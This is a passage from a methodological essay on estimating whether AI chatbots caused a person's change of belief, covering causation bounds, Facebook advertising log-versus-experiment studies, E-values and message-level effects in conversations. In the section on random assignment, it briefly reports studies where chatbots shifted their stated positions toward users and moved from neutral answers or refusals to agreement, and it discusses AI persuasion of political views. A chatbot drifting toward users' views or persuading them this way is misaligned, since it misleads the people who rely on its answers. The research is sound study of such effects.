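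Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because the probability may be well above the lower bound. For the same reason, a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is unlikely. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, says that such a figure alone does not settle the question. In the 0.40 and 0.30 example, the probability could still be 0.9.

Sampling error complicates the rule. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter test, in which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk must exceed 2. Suppose 120 of 200 exposed people support the scheme and 50 of 200 unexposed people do. The relative risk is 2.4, but its confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.1, so the result fails the test. With the same percentages and 1,000 people in each group, the interval would start at about 2.1 and the result would pass.

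Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise an objection that larger samples do not remove. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, when only 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six extra cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought all 24 cases forward by five years, so that six soldiers who would have fallen ill after the 20 years did so within them. The excess is 6 out of 24, or 25%, in both scenarios, but in the second the radiation harmed all 24 soldiers.

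People can adopt beliefs early in the same way. Suppose 100 residents all oppose the scheme at first, and 40 support it after using chatbots for three months. Without chatbots, 30 would. The chatbots may have persuaded ten people who would otherwise have stayed opposed. Or they may have made all 40 people change their minds two weeks early, including ten who would otherwise have done so after the third month ended. If we assume no backlash, the probability of necessity for support at the end of the third month is 0.25 in both cases. This figure excludes the other 30 people in the second case, who changed their minds early but would have done so by the end of the month anyway.

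Whether those two weeks matter depends on what Marta did in them. If the town voted on the scheme at the end of the third month, only her belief on that day counts. If she signed a contract in the sixth week, the relevant outcome is her belief that week, and an effect that had vanished by the end of the third month could still be the reason she signed.

The choice of date can also hide a large effect. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies. Rabies killed them, but all of them would have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, so the number of excess deaths at that date is zero. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes a study of four people. An exposed man dies during the study, and his unexposed twin dies later, but before it ends. Nobody in the other pair dies. Half of each group is dead at the end, so the relative risk is 1, although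 the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

The legal definition of a cause makes the problem worse because, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count an exposure as a cause if it only made the outcome happen sooner. A relative risk measured at the end of a period can then understate the share of cases that the exposure caused. Experts often treat the share calculated from the relative risk as the share caused, without qualification. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes this as one of their most common errors and says it has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

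Defenders of the doubled-risk rule reply that claimants usually have no evidence that an exposure merely hastened an outcome (*Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk*, a legal commentary). This is a reasonable point against a claimant who has to prove the case, but hastening may have happened even if there is no evidence of it. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a law blog post, argues that researchers could calculate relative risks for specific periods after first exposure.

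Weekly ratings in both groups would allow something similar for beliefs. If chatbots only hasten support, the unexposed group should eventually catch up. If their persuasion fades, as it did in the long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, support in the exposed group should fall. The ratings would help to separate these patterns at the group level, but they still wouldn't show whether Marta would have become a supporter two weeks later without a chatbot.

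### What Marta's first rating adds

The bounds become more informative when we compare Marta with people who resemble her. Her first rating is probably the most useful thing to match on. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice chatbots, first and second opinion ratings correlated at 0.94, where 1 would mean that the first predicts the second perfectly. In two of the three chatbot conditions, the effect was also stronger among people who had initially disagreed with the model.

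Suppose the experiment with p1 = 0.40 and p0 = 0.30 also recorded who was opposed at the start. The invented numbers below describe 100 people in each arm.

| Starting view | Supporters without exposure | Supporters with exposure | Probability of necessity for an exposed supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 opposed | 6 | 18 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 25 in favour | 24 | 22 | 0 to 0.05 |
| All 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.30 to 0.48 if we don't know how this supporter started |

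Marta started at 35, so the first row applies to her. Without the exposure, only 6 of the 75 initial opponents would support the scheme, so at least 12 of the 18 who do support it must have been persuaded. This raises her lower bound from 0.25 to 0.67 without any new experiment. A supporter who started in favour would almost certainly have supported the scheme without the chatbots.

*The Probability of Causation* shows that a characteristic researchers recorded in the experiment can narrow the bounds even when nobody recorded it for the person in question. In the last row, this result lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.48, so a supporter whose starting view is unknown would probably have been a supporter without the chatbots.

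More information doesn't always give a narrower range for a particular person. In the aspirin example from *The Probability of Causation*, the lower bound is 0.5 when nobody measures a certain characteristic. It rises to 0.8 for patients with the characteristic and falls to 0 for those without it. Each added trait also splits the experiment into smaller groups, which makes the estimates of p1 and p0 less certain. A first rating from three months earlier will probably predict less well than one from the same session.

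Information about the steps between exposure and outcome can lower the upper bound. In one example, which assumes that aspirin works entirely through one intermediate change in the body, data on that change could narrow the range from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76. For Marta, the intermediate step might be coming to believe that the scheme will lower rents. But the systems would have to affect her support only through that belief, which is doubtful because they also discussed traffic and schools. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another can tighten the bounds.

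The range of possible values for the probability of causation often remains wide after all this. *The Probability of Causation* ends by expressing sympathy for a judge who must decide whether causation is more likely than not but can conclude only that its probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

### When people choose their own exposure

Marta chose to use chatbots rather than being assigned to, and her choice may be related to what she would have believed without them. If so, the bounds from the experiment might not hold for her. Tian and Pearl address this by combining the experiment with a survey of people who chose for themselves.

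Suppose the experiment shows that 30 of every 100 residents would support the scheme without chatbots. A survey of 100 residents of the same town finds 50 users and 50 non-users. Of the non-users, 24 support the scheme. The other 6 people who would support it without chatbots must therefore be users. If 20 users support the scheme, at least 14 of them would not have done so otherwise, and the probability of necessity for a supporter who chose to use chatbots is at least 14/20, or 0.70. As a formula:

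lower bound = (share of all residents who support it − p0) / (share who both use chatbots and support it)

In this example that is (0.44 − 0.30)/0.20. The survey alone would have suggested the opposite, because users support the scheme less often than non-users (40% against 48%). The users in this town were much more sceptical to begin with.

Combining the data can also weaken the case. If only 10 non-users supported the scheme, 20 users would have supported it without chatbots. These could be the same 20 users who support it now, so the lower bound would be zero.

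Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, with numbers they say are contrived. In an experiment, a drug raises deaths from 14 to 16 per 1,000, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity for a death after taking it is 0.125. In a survey where half the patients choose the drug, 2 per 1,000 users die and 28 per 1,000 non-users do. The deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is all the deaths expected if nobody took the drug. This means no user would have died without the drug, so the probability of necessity is 1 for each user who died.

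For Marta, this method would require an experiment that kept a random sample of her town away from the three systems for three months. Existing persuasion experiments do not provide the number the method needs, because their control groups can use their usual apps again after a few minutes.

Without an experiment, assumptions about who uses chatbots can still give an upper limit on the probability of necessity. Suppose that chatbots stop nobody from supporting the scheme, and that users would be at least as likely as non-users to support it if both groups were exposed, and also if neither was. Jun and Lee show that the upper limit is then (p1 − p0)/p1, calculated from a survey of users and non-users. If 40% of users and 30% of non-users support the scheme, the probability is at most 0.25. In a randomized experiment, the same percentages would make 0.25 the lowest possible value.

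Jun and Lee applied these assumptions to 56 television debates in seven countries to see whether people's stated voting intentions matched their eventual votes. They estimate that, among people whose intentions and votes would not have matched without the debates, the debates produced a match for at most about 3%. A similar limit in Marta's case would help someone disputing a chatbot's influence, but it depends on the users having leaned towards the scheme, and in the survey example above they leaned strongly against it.

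### What a yes-or-no belief leaves out

Counting every rating above 50 as support discards most of the information in a 0-to-100 scale. Marta ended at 70. If she would have been at 49 without the chatbots, they were necessary for her support. If she would have been at 51, they were not, even though the effect is nearly the same size (19 points instead of 21). Someone the chatbots moved from 55 to 95 would count as unaffected. If the cutoff were 75, Marta would not count as a supporter, so we would not ask whether the chatbots were necessary for her support.

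*Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for outcomes with more than two values, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit formulas for them. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) deals with outcomes that have an order, as belief ratings do. These methods let us ask how likely it is that someone whose rating ended between 65 and 75 would have been at 50 or below without the chatbots.

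Asking about a narrower range of ratings can give a less informative answer. Suppose 40 of 100 exposed people rate the scheme above 50, including 5 who rate it between 65 and 75, and 30 of 100 unexposed people rate it above 50. At most 30 of the 40 exposed supporters would have supported the scheme without exposure, so the probability that a supporter's support depended on exposure is at least 0.25. But those 30 could include all 5 people between 65 and 75 or none of them, so the probability for someone in that range could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

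Assuming that chatbots push nobody away is no longer enough to determine the answer. An analyst could instead assume that people would rank in the same order, from least to most in favour, with or without the chatbots. This assumption could narrow the range considerably, but an experiment cannot confirm it, because that would require observing the same person's belief both with and without exposure.

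## Advertising on Facebook: exposure logs checked against experiments

Most analysts who want to know how chatbots changed their users' beliefs will have a log but no experiment. They can compare users with non-users and adjust for known differences, but they can't tell how much confounding remains in the result. In online advertising, Facebook records who saw an ad and who later bought the product, and it also runs randomized experiments on the same campaigns. Researchers can therefore estimate a campaign's effect from the log alone and compare that estimate with the experimental result to see how much confounding remains.

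Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, checked exposure logs against experiments for 15 American campaigns from 2015, with 1.6 billion ad views. Because people log in to Facebook, the company could follow the same person from phone to computer. A piece of code on the advertiser's website recorded purchases, registrations or page views.

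### One campaign, two answers

In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the target audience into a test group, who could see the campaign's ads, and a control group, who could not. Advertisers compete for each ad space in an automatic auction. When the campaign won a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up's ad instead. "Not exposed" therefore means seeing the ads that would have appeared if the campaign had not run.

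One retailer's campaign, Study 4, included 25.5 million people. In the test group, 0.045% bought something online, compared with 0.033% in the control group. But only 37% of the test group saw an ad. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, the whole difference of 0.012 percentage points came from those 37%, so the effect on people who saw an ad was about 0.033 points. Of these people, 0.079% bought something, and about 0.046% would have done so without the ads. The ads therefore raised their purchases by 73%, which advertisers call the lift.

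Gordon and colleagues then imitated an advertiser with no experiment by discarding the control group and comparing people in the test group who saw an ad with those who did not. This gave a lift of 316%.

An error of this size could change the outcome of a lawsuit. The experiment's lift of 73% is a relative risk of 1.73, so the probability of necessity is at least 0.42 for someone who saw the ads and bought. The log's lift of 316% would imply a probability of at least 0.76. Under the doubled-risk rule, the log would show that the ads more likely than not caused the purchase, but the experiment would not.

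### Why likely buyers see more ads

The simple comparison overstates the effect mainly because the people who see an ad would have bought more anyway. People who spend more time online are more likely to see an ad and to shop online, while someone on holiday may do neither. Facebook's delivery system also learns during a campaign which users tend to respond and favours similar users in the auction. Other advertisers affect exposure too. If one bids heavily for mothers, fewer mothers will see the campaign's ads.

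These processes can also make an ad look less effective than it was. For example, a system that optimizes for clicks may show the ad to people who click often but buy little.

### Matching people on their records

Analysts try to remove this confounding by comparing people whose records look alike. They might compare 30-year-old women who saw the ad with 30-year-old women who did not. With hundreds of recorded traits, hardly anyone has an exact match, so analysts often use a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with those traits will be exposed. They match exposed people with unexposed people who have similar scores, or sort everyone into groups by score (stratification).

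The invented numbers below apply this to 200 residents of Marta's town.

| Residents | Users: number and average support | Non-users: number and average support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 likely to use chatbots | 80, average 62 | 20, average 57 |
| 100 unlikely to use chatbots | 20, average 42 | 80, average 37 |
| All 200 | 100, average 58 | 100, average 41 |

The overall difference is 17 points, but within each group it is only 5. Five points is the correct estimate if users and non-users in the same group don't differ in anything else that affects support. Each group must also contain both users and non-users so that they can be compared.

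Regression adjustment relies on the same assumptions. It uses people's traits to predict the missing outcome, such as what a person who saw the ad would have done without it.

Gordon and colleagues used several versions of these methods. Their data included age, gender, Facebook activity, census information and a score that Facebook calculated from many characteristics and behaviours. The table shows the estimated lift in purchases for six campaigns.

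| Campaign | Simple comparison | Matched on age and gender | Stratified on all variables | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 11 | 392% | 275% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Study 4 | 316% | 222% | 99% | 73% |
| Study 1 | 217% | 116% | 94% | 30% |
| Study 5 | 678% | 511% | 306% | 450% |
| Study 15 | 126% | 26% | −13% | 2.4% |
| Study 9 | 4,074% | 3,414% | 1,724% | 2.4% |

Stratification almost reproduced the experimental result in Study 11 but was far off in Study 9. It overcorrected in Studies 5 and 15. No method was consistently best, and in half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three.

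Matching made the exposed and unexposed groups similar on the recorded traits in all 15 campaigns, including Study 9, so an analyst without the experiment could not have told the good estimates from the bad ones by checking the matches. The remaining error must have come largely from unrecorded differences between the groups.

The researchers also calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to correct the stratified estimates. In Study 4, a variable about as informative as the census data would have been enough. In Study 9, the missing variable would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the researchers' variables together.

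### A larger test with machine learning

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether more data and newer methods would do better, using 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. They had more than 5,000 features for each user, including interests, recent activity and earlier purchases from the advertiser. They also had Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to do what the advertiser wanted, which is a major factor in who wins the ad auction.

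They compared stratified matching with double machine learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. One model predicts from the features whether each person will see the ad.
2. A second model predicts whether the person will buy.
3. The analyst tests whether people who saw the ad more often than predicted also bought more often than predicted.

The researchers fitted each model on two thirds of the people and applied it to the remaining third, rotating until everyone had a prediction. This matters because a model tested on the data used to fit it seems more accurate than it is. Double machine learning can handle thousands of variables and complicated relationships between them, but, like matching, it cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded.

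The 663 experiments measured 1,673 outcomes. The table gives the median lift for each type.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Stratified matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results for 75% of the outcomes, and estimates from stratified matching did so for 89%. Both methods usually came closer than the simple comparison, but for roughly one outcome in five, adjustment made the estimate worse. The errors went in both directions. For one group of final-step outcomes, the median lift was 3.7% in the experiments, but double machine learning gave a median of −6.9%.

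Across the many experiments, the methods' errors tended to be smaller when few people would have bought without the ads, when the campaign sought new customers instead of people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and when a smaller share of the test group saw an ad. The last pattern casts doubt on the earlier study's suggestion that Study 9 went wrong because only 6.6% of its test group saw an ad.

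Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook auctions each ad space but typically does not keep all the information that decided the auction. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who recorded individual bids through a purpose-built bidding system and obtained an estimate that matched an experiment. This is only one study, but it suggests that a log might be enough to estimate the effect of exposure if it contained what determined the exposure.

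### Where adjustment worked

Data on past behaviour can sometimes make up for the lack of random assignment. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people share a web link because a friend shared it first. Friends tend to like the same things, so they may share the same link without influencing each other. In a large experiment, Facebook randomly hid some friends' links from some users. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time when they could see that a friend had shared it and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid the friend's link, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

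The researchers then replaced the experimental control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link. Without adjustment, exposure appeared to make sharing 28.5 times as likely, an overestimate of 320%. Adjusting for age and gender reduced the overestimate only to 231%. Adding how often each user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months reduced it to 31%. With 3,719 variables, including past sharing from thousands of other websites, the estimate fell to 7.4 times as likely. This removed 97% of the original error, and the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

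The method worked much less well for websites that few people had shared before. For the least popular fifth, all the adjusted estimates were still biased by about the same amount, because past sharing contained little information about who was interested. Eckles and Bakshy therefore warn against relying on this kind of adjustment for new or rare behaviour. Both disclosed significant financial interests in Facebook.

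The large effect also made the remaining error easier to tolerate. An estimate of 7.4 instead of 6.8 is less than 10% too high. But if an ad raised purchases by 5%, the same proportional error in the relative risk would produce an estimated increase of about 15%. The effect of chatbots on support for a housing scheme is unlikely to be close to sevenfold, so a similar error could matter a lot.

### Which case resembles a conversation with AI

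Marta chooses the system, the topic and the moment, rather than being shown the scheme through an auction, which removes one source of confounding found in advertising. But her choice may depend directly on her changing opinion. She probably asks the assistant most about housing in the same weeks that she reads the local news and talks to her neighbour about it. Facebook could in principle store everything that went into an auction, but a chatbot company cannot record what made Marta curious unless she mentions it.

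The closest equivalent to a count of earlier links from the same website would be a record of Marta's views on housing before she first discussed the scheme with an AI system. For a long-standing subject such as party politics, old messages or survey answers might provide such a record. For a newly announced housing scheme, there may be little to use, as with a website that few people have shared before. Messages from the sixth week are a poor substitute because they may already reflect what the systems told her in the first five weeks. Adjusting for them could remove part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

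A chatbot company also lacks a comparison group like the one in the advertising studies. Facebook had the same kinds of records for people who saw an ad and people who did not, but a chatbot company has no logs for residents who never used its product. It could compare users who discussed the scheme with users who discussed something else, but choosing to discuss the scheme is a sign of interest in it. The company would also have no record of either group's beliefs unless someone asked about them.

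These differences suggest that the error in Marta's scheme would be closer to the errors in the advertising studies than to the small error Eckles and Bakshy achieved. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these studies involved chatbots. The advertising studies also measured the effects of whole campaigns, without dividing the credit among individual ads.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

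Analysts who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose the E-value for this purpose.

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of chatbot users and 30% of non-users support the scheme, a relative risk (RR) of 2. Hoping to buy a home might explain the difference. Let a be how many times more common this hope is among users than among non-users, and b how many times more likely it makes someone to support the scheme. The confounder can inflate the relative risk by at most this factor:

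ab / (a + b − 1)

If every user hopes to buy a home but only 40% of non-users do, a is 2.5. If 60% of hopeful buyers support the scheme and 10% of other people do, b is 6. Then 60% of users and 30% of non-users support it (24% who are hopeful buyers and 6% who are not), even if chatbots changed nobody's mind. The formula gives 15/7.5, or 2, which equals the ratio of 60% to 30%, so the confounder explains the whole difference.

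The E-value is the strength required when a and b are equal. Calling that common value E, we need E²/(2E − 1) = RR, which gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A hidden confounder with both ratios below 3.41 could not explain the whole result. If one ratio is below 3.41, the other must be above it to explain the whole result, as with 2.5 and 6 above. These ratios describe what the confounder adds after the analyst has adjusted for recorded traits, so the same E-value is more reassuring in a study that has adjusted for many of them.

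VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, with an interval from 1.8 to 8.7. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate but 3.0 for the lower end of the interval.

A confounder can change a conclusion by explaining only part of the result. According to CRAN's *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a guide to software for these calculations, reducing a relative risk of 2.5 to 1.5 requires an E-value of 2.72. By the same method, reducing it only to 2, the threshold in the doubled-risk rule, requires an E-value of 1.81.

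A high E-value does not show that hidden confounding is weak. VanderWeele and Ding caution that it must be read in context and does not account for other problems, such as errors in measuring exposure or belief. In Study 9, for example, the stratified estimate was a lift of 1,724%, which is a relative risk of about 18 and gives an E-value of about 36. An analyst might reasonably have dismissed such a strong confounder, but the experiment found a lift of only 2.4%.

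## Which message in a conversation made the difference

The advertising experiments estimated the effect of a whole campaign, and most persuasion experiments estimate the effect of a whole conversation. People who blame a chatbot are often blaming something narrower, such as a single answer. Suppose that in the sixth week Marta asks the assistant whether the housing scheme will bring more traffic. It replies with figures from a study that predicts few extra cars, and her later messages sound more favourable to the scheme. To find out whether that reply changed her mind, we need to know what she would have believed afterwards if the assistant had replied differently.

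### Why random assignment of the chatbot isn't enough

In Fresh and Shin's example, the therapist and the troll got the same rude chatbot but had very different conversations. An outsider who rated the transcripts for rudeness would rate the therapist's low and the troll's very high.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot's rudeness affects trust in democratic institutions, and that therapists average 70 out of 100 on trust and trolls 40, whatever the chatbot says to them. If the trolls have the rude transcripts and the therapists have the polite ones, people with rude transcripts will show 30 points less trust, even though rudeness affected no one. Comparing everyone randomly assigned the rude chatbot with everyone assigned a polite one avoids this error, because each group has about as many trolls. But that comparison estimates the effect of being assigned the rude chatbot, which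 differs from the effect of rudeness because some people assigned to it had fairly polite conversations.

Researchers can try to correct for this by treating the random assignment as a nudge towards rude conversations (an instrumental variable). If the rude chatbot lowers average trust by 2 points and raises the share of rude conversations from 10% to 50%, dividing 2 by 0.4 gives an estimated drop of 5 points. This estimate applies only to people whose conversations turned rude because of the chatbot, a group that includes the troll but not the therapist. The method also assumes that the chatbot affects trust only through rudeness and never makes anyone's conversation more polite. Fresh and Shin consider these assumptions demanding, since a rude chatbot may change how long people talk, and some people withdraw when provoked.

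There is evidence that chatbots change their positions in response to the people they talk to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), when the opinions of a participant and a chatbot moved closer together, the change came mainly from the chatbot in 62% of cases, or 64% if the researchers had personalized it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 289 conversations between models and simulated users. The model kept the same position for all five turns in only 31.5% of them, and in 26.6% it went from a neutral answer or a refusal to agreeing with the claim under discussion.

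Assigning a persuasion strategy has the same limitation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly gave the model one of eight strategies in its instructions, which let them compare strategies but not individual messages. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the most effective condition for changing behaviour combined all the strategies in one prompt, and the model chose techniques as the conversation went on. If the model used emotional appeals mainly on people who were resisting, counting techniques in the transcripts would make them look less effective than they were.

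### Different effects of the same conversation

Fresh and Shin separate several effects that researchers tend to treat as one. They define a policy as the rule for how a chatbot replies to any conversation history. It includes the system prompt, the model version and the settings.

| Effect of | Question | What a researcher would have to randomize |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What does being placed in the rude condition do? | The condition |
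| Opening message | What does starting with an insult do? | The first message |
| Policy | What does using one chatbot instead of another do? | The rule that produces the replies |
| A message, given the history | What if the reply at this point had been different? | The reply at that point |
| Whole conversation | What does having this conversation instead of that one do? | The entire exchange, including the person's side |
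| Feature | What does rudeness do? | Rudeness, with everything else in the text unchanged |
| Cumulative dose | What do ten rude replies do, compared with two? | The number of rude replies, with everything else unchanged |

An ordinary experiment can randomize the condition, the opening message or the policy, but not a whole conversation if the person is free to answer. In Marta's log, the assistant's opening message is no easier to study than its later ones, because it already responds to what she wrote.

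Some trials compare a single fixed message with a conversation. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 915 American adults who had never completed screening to receive no message, expert-written materials, one AI-written message or a chatbot conversation. The two AI conditions raised people's intention to take a stool test by 12.9 to 13.8 points, compared with 7.5 for the expert materials. The trial detected no significant difference between the chatbot and the single message, although people spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot. The extra turns may have added little on average, but we can't tell from this which of the chatbot's messages mattered. Several of them together might have had the same effect as the single message.

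### The effect of one message

Let H be the conversation history before a given message, and let a and a′ be two messages that could come next. The message effect is:

message effect = average of [Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] over people with history H

Y(H, a) is the belief a person would end up with if the conversation had reached H and the chatbot had then said a. For Marta, a is the reply with the traffic figures. The alternative a′ might be a reply saying that nobody has studied the traffic yet.

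Both outcomes include everything that happens after the message. Suppose Marta asks about schools only because she saw the traffic figures, and the answer changes her mind. Her change of mind is then an effect of the traffic reply, even if she didn't find the figures convincing. It is also an effect of the answer about schools, so we can't add up the effects of separate messages to get the effect of the conversation.

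Asking people for their opinion more often does not measure the effect of a single message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rate their support for a proposition after every message they receive, up to ten in all. If someone's rating rises from 40 to 46 after the fourth message, that message may not have caused the shift. The person may still have been thinking about the third message, or may have persuaded themselves while writing a reply. Fresh and Shin cite earlier research suggesting that people's own statements can change what they believe.

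### Three conditions and how they fail

Fresh and Shin require three conditions to estimate a message's effect from recorded conversations. One of these, sequential ignorability, is that the next message is as good as random among people with the same history, so nothing else affects both the message and the later belief. They expect this condition to fail because people's traits shape the conversation. An engaged or conciliatory person draws different replies from the chatbot and may also be easier to persuade.

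Consistency means that "this message after this history" describes one definite event. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot telling two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. After a respectful exchange this sounds sincere, but after a series of dismissive replies it sounds patronizing. The analyst can avoid this problem by holding the whole history fixed, but grouping conversations that merely look similar brings it back. A text log can also omit differences in delivery, such as whether Marta read a reply or heard it in a synthetic voice.

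Positivity means that each message being compared has some chance of being sent after the same conversation history. If a chatbot always answers a distrustful person politely, its records contain no information about how a rude answer at that point would have affected the person.

### Can a hidden trait affect the next message?

Fresh and Shin argue that sequential ignorability can fail even among people with the same recorded history. In an appendix, they state that a hidden trait, such as curiosity or resistance to persuasion, can still affect which message comes next. They accept that the condition could hold if the history captured everything relevant, but doubt that the history does.

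This seems too pessimistic for a chatbot with a complete log. The history has to contain everything the model received, but not everything about the person, because a person's traits can influence the reply only through that input. Fresh and Shin's own definition of a policy implies this, since a policy turns a history into a message or into probabilities for different messages. If the therapist and the troll have the same complete history and the chatbot follows the same policy, each possible reply is equally likely for both of them.

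*Heads or Tails* (2025) describes how a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the input, the output so far and a fresh random number. Marta's curiosity affects the input, through what she types, but not the random numbers. If we hold the full input fixed, whether she gets the traffic figures depends only on chance.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, make this assumption for single replies. They study logs in which people choose their own model. This creates confounding because a reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly. But they treat a given model's output as determined "by its input and internal randomness rather than by who is asking", provided the log includes every input that affected it.

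Jin and Syrgkanis limit the assumption to a single round and say that it generally fails over several. That is true if the analyst holds only the start of the conversation fixed, because later replies depend on what the person said in between. But if the analyst examines one reply at a time and holds all the text before it fixed, each reply is again a single output from a known input, so sequential ignorability should hold at every turn. This last step is an inference from how language models work, and Jin and Syrgkanis do not claim or test it.

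An example shows why having the complete input matters. Suppose 200 people have the same visible history, and half are curious and half are hostile. Whatever the chatbot says, the curious people will end at 60 and the hostile people at 40. If the model sends the traffic figures to each person with a probability of 0.6, about 60 people of each kind get them. Those who get the figures and those who don't both average 50, which correctly shows no effect.

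Now suppose the model also draws on stored memories that are missing from the log, and sends the figures to 80 curious people and 40 hostile ones. The people who get them average 53.3, and the others average 45. The difference of 8.3 points is entirely due to confounding.

Unrecorded search results would cause the same problem, and so would a company quietly sending some users to a different model version. A voice assistant might respond to hesitation that doesn't appear in the transcript. If Marta asked for a new answer several times and the log kept only the one she liked, she would have helped select the message. The argument also doesn't apply to human canvassers, who can react to facial expressions.

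### Most histories occur only once

Even if the next message is as good as random among people with the same history, usually only one person has that history. Nobody else typed exactly what Marta typed in her first six weeks. Real turns in a conversation can go in far more than ten ways, but even with only ten, six turns would produce a million possible histories, compared with the 18,978 conversations in the four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026.

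Random sampling may not produce much variety either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. Marta's question about traffic isn't a request for a random number, but a model might still answer it in much the same way every time. On a setting that always picks the most probable token, the model would ideally give the same answer to the same input. In that case, even an enormous log would have no record of what happens after a different answer.

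Analysts can instead group similar histories, for example by topic and tone. Fresh and Shin's concern about hidden traits applies fully to comparisons within these groups. In a group of all friendly questions about traffic, curious people may phrase their questions more precisely, get fuller answers and be easier to persuade. The group label omits the exact wording that the model responded to.

An average over such groups also depends on how common each kind of conversation is. If a rude reply lowers trust by 6 points in polite conversations and has no effect in rude ones, the average drop is 4.8 points if 80% of conversations are polite and 1.2 points if 20% are.

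### Reweighting the conversations

If an analyst knows how likely the model was to give each reply, unique histories can still be useful. Suppose a company wants to know what its users would have believed on average if the assistant had followed another policy, such as mentioning drawbacks more often. It can give more weight to the recorded conversations that the new policy would have made more likely:

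weight of a conversation = product over all turns of (new probability of the reply ÷ old probability of the reply)

The company multiplies each person's outcome by the weight of their conversation and averages the results.

The formula contains no probabilities for the person's messages because they cancel out. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the model's replies and the person's messages, each given what came before. Given the same history, the person has the same probability of writing a particular message under either policy. The company therefore doesn't need to know how Marta decides what to type.

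Suppose a conversation has one reply, and the old policy gives the traffic figures 80% of the time while the new one would give them 50% of the time. Of 100 people under the old policy, 80 got the figures and ended at an average of 60, while the other 20 ended at an average of 40. The weights are 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for people who got the figures and 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for the others. The weighted average, which is the estimated average under the new policy, is 50, compared with 56 under the old one.

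Longer conversations make the weights unstable. If the new policy makes each reply twice as likely as the old one did, a six-turn conversation has a weight of 64 and a ten-turn conversation has a weight of 1,024. Six turns was the median in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and ten was the maximum. A single person in a study of thousands could then largely determine the result.

A ratio of 2 is also small for a long reply. The AI in those experiments wrote 294 words per reply. If the new policy made each word 1% more likely, the ratio for one reply would be about 19, and the weight after six such replies would be about 42 million.

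*The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018) used such weights for recorded dialogues and notes that they are known for "very high, possibly infinite, variance". Truncating the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reweighted logs from a health-coaching system. The researchers described each reply only by its tool and style, evaluated each turn separately and capped the ratios at 50. They do not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's value over a whole conversation.

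Changing the policy at only one turn keeps the weights much smaller, because the ratio at every other turn is 1. This brings the estimate closer to the effect of a single message, but it is still an average over many conversations. It also covers only replies that the old policy could have given.

### Separating a message's tone from the rest

People often care less about the exact words of a reply than about some feature of it, such as warmth. Features recur much more often than exact texts. But a message has many features, and randomly assigning messages doesn't separate their effects.

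For example, suppose warmth raises support by 1 point and each checkable fact raises it by half a point. If warm replies contain four more facts on average, people who get them end up 3 points higher, and 2 of those points come from the facts. Fresh and Shin call this feature bundling bias:

observed difference = effect of warmth + effect of everything else that differs between warm and other replies

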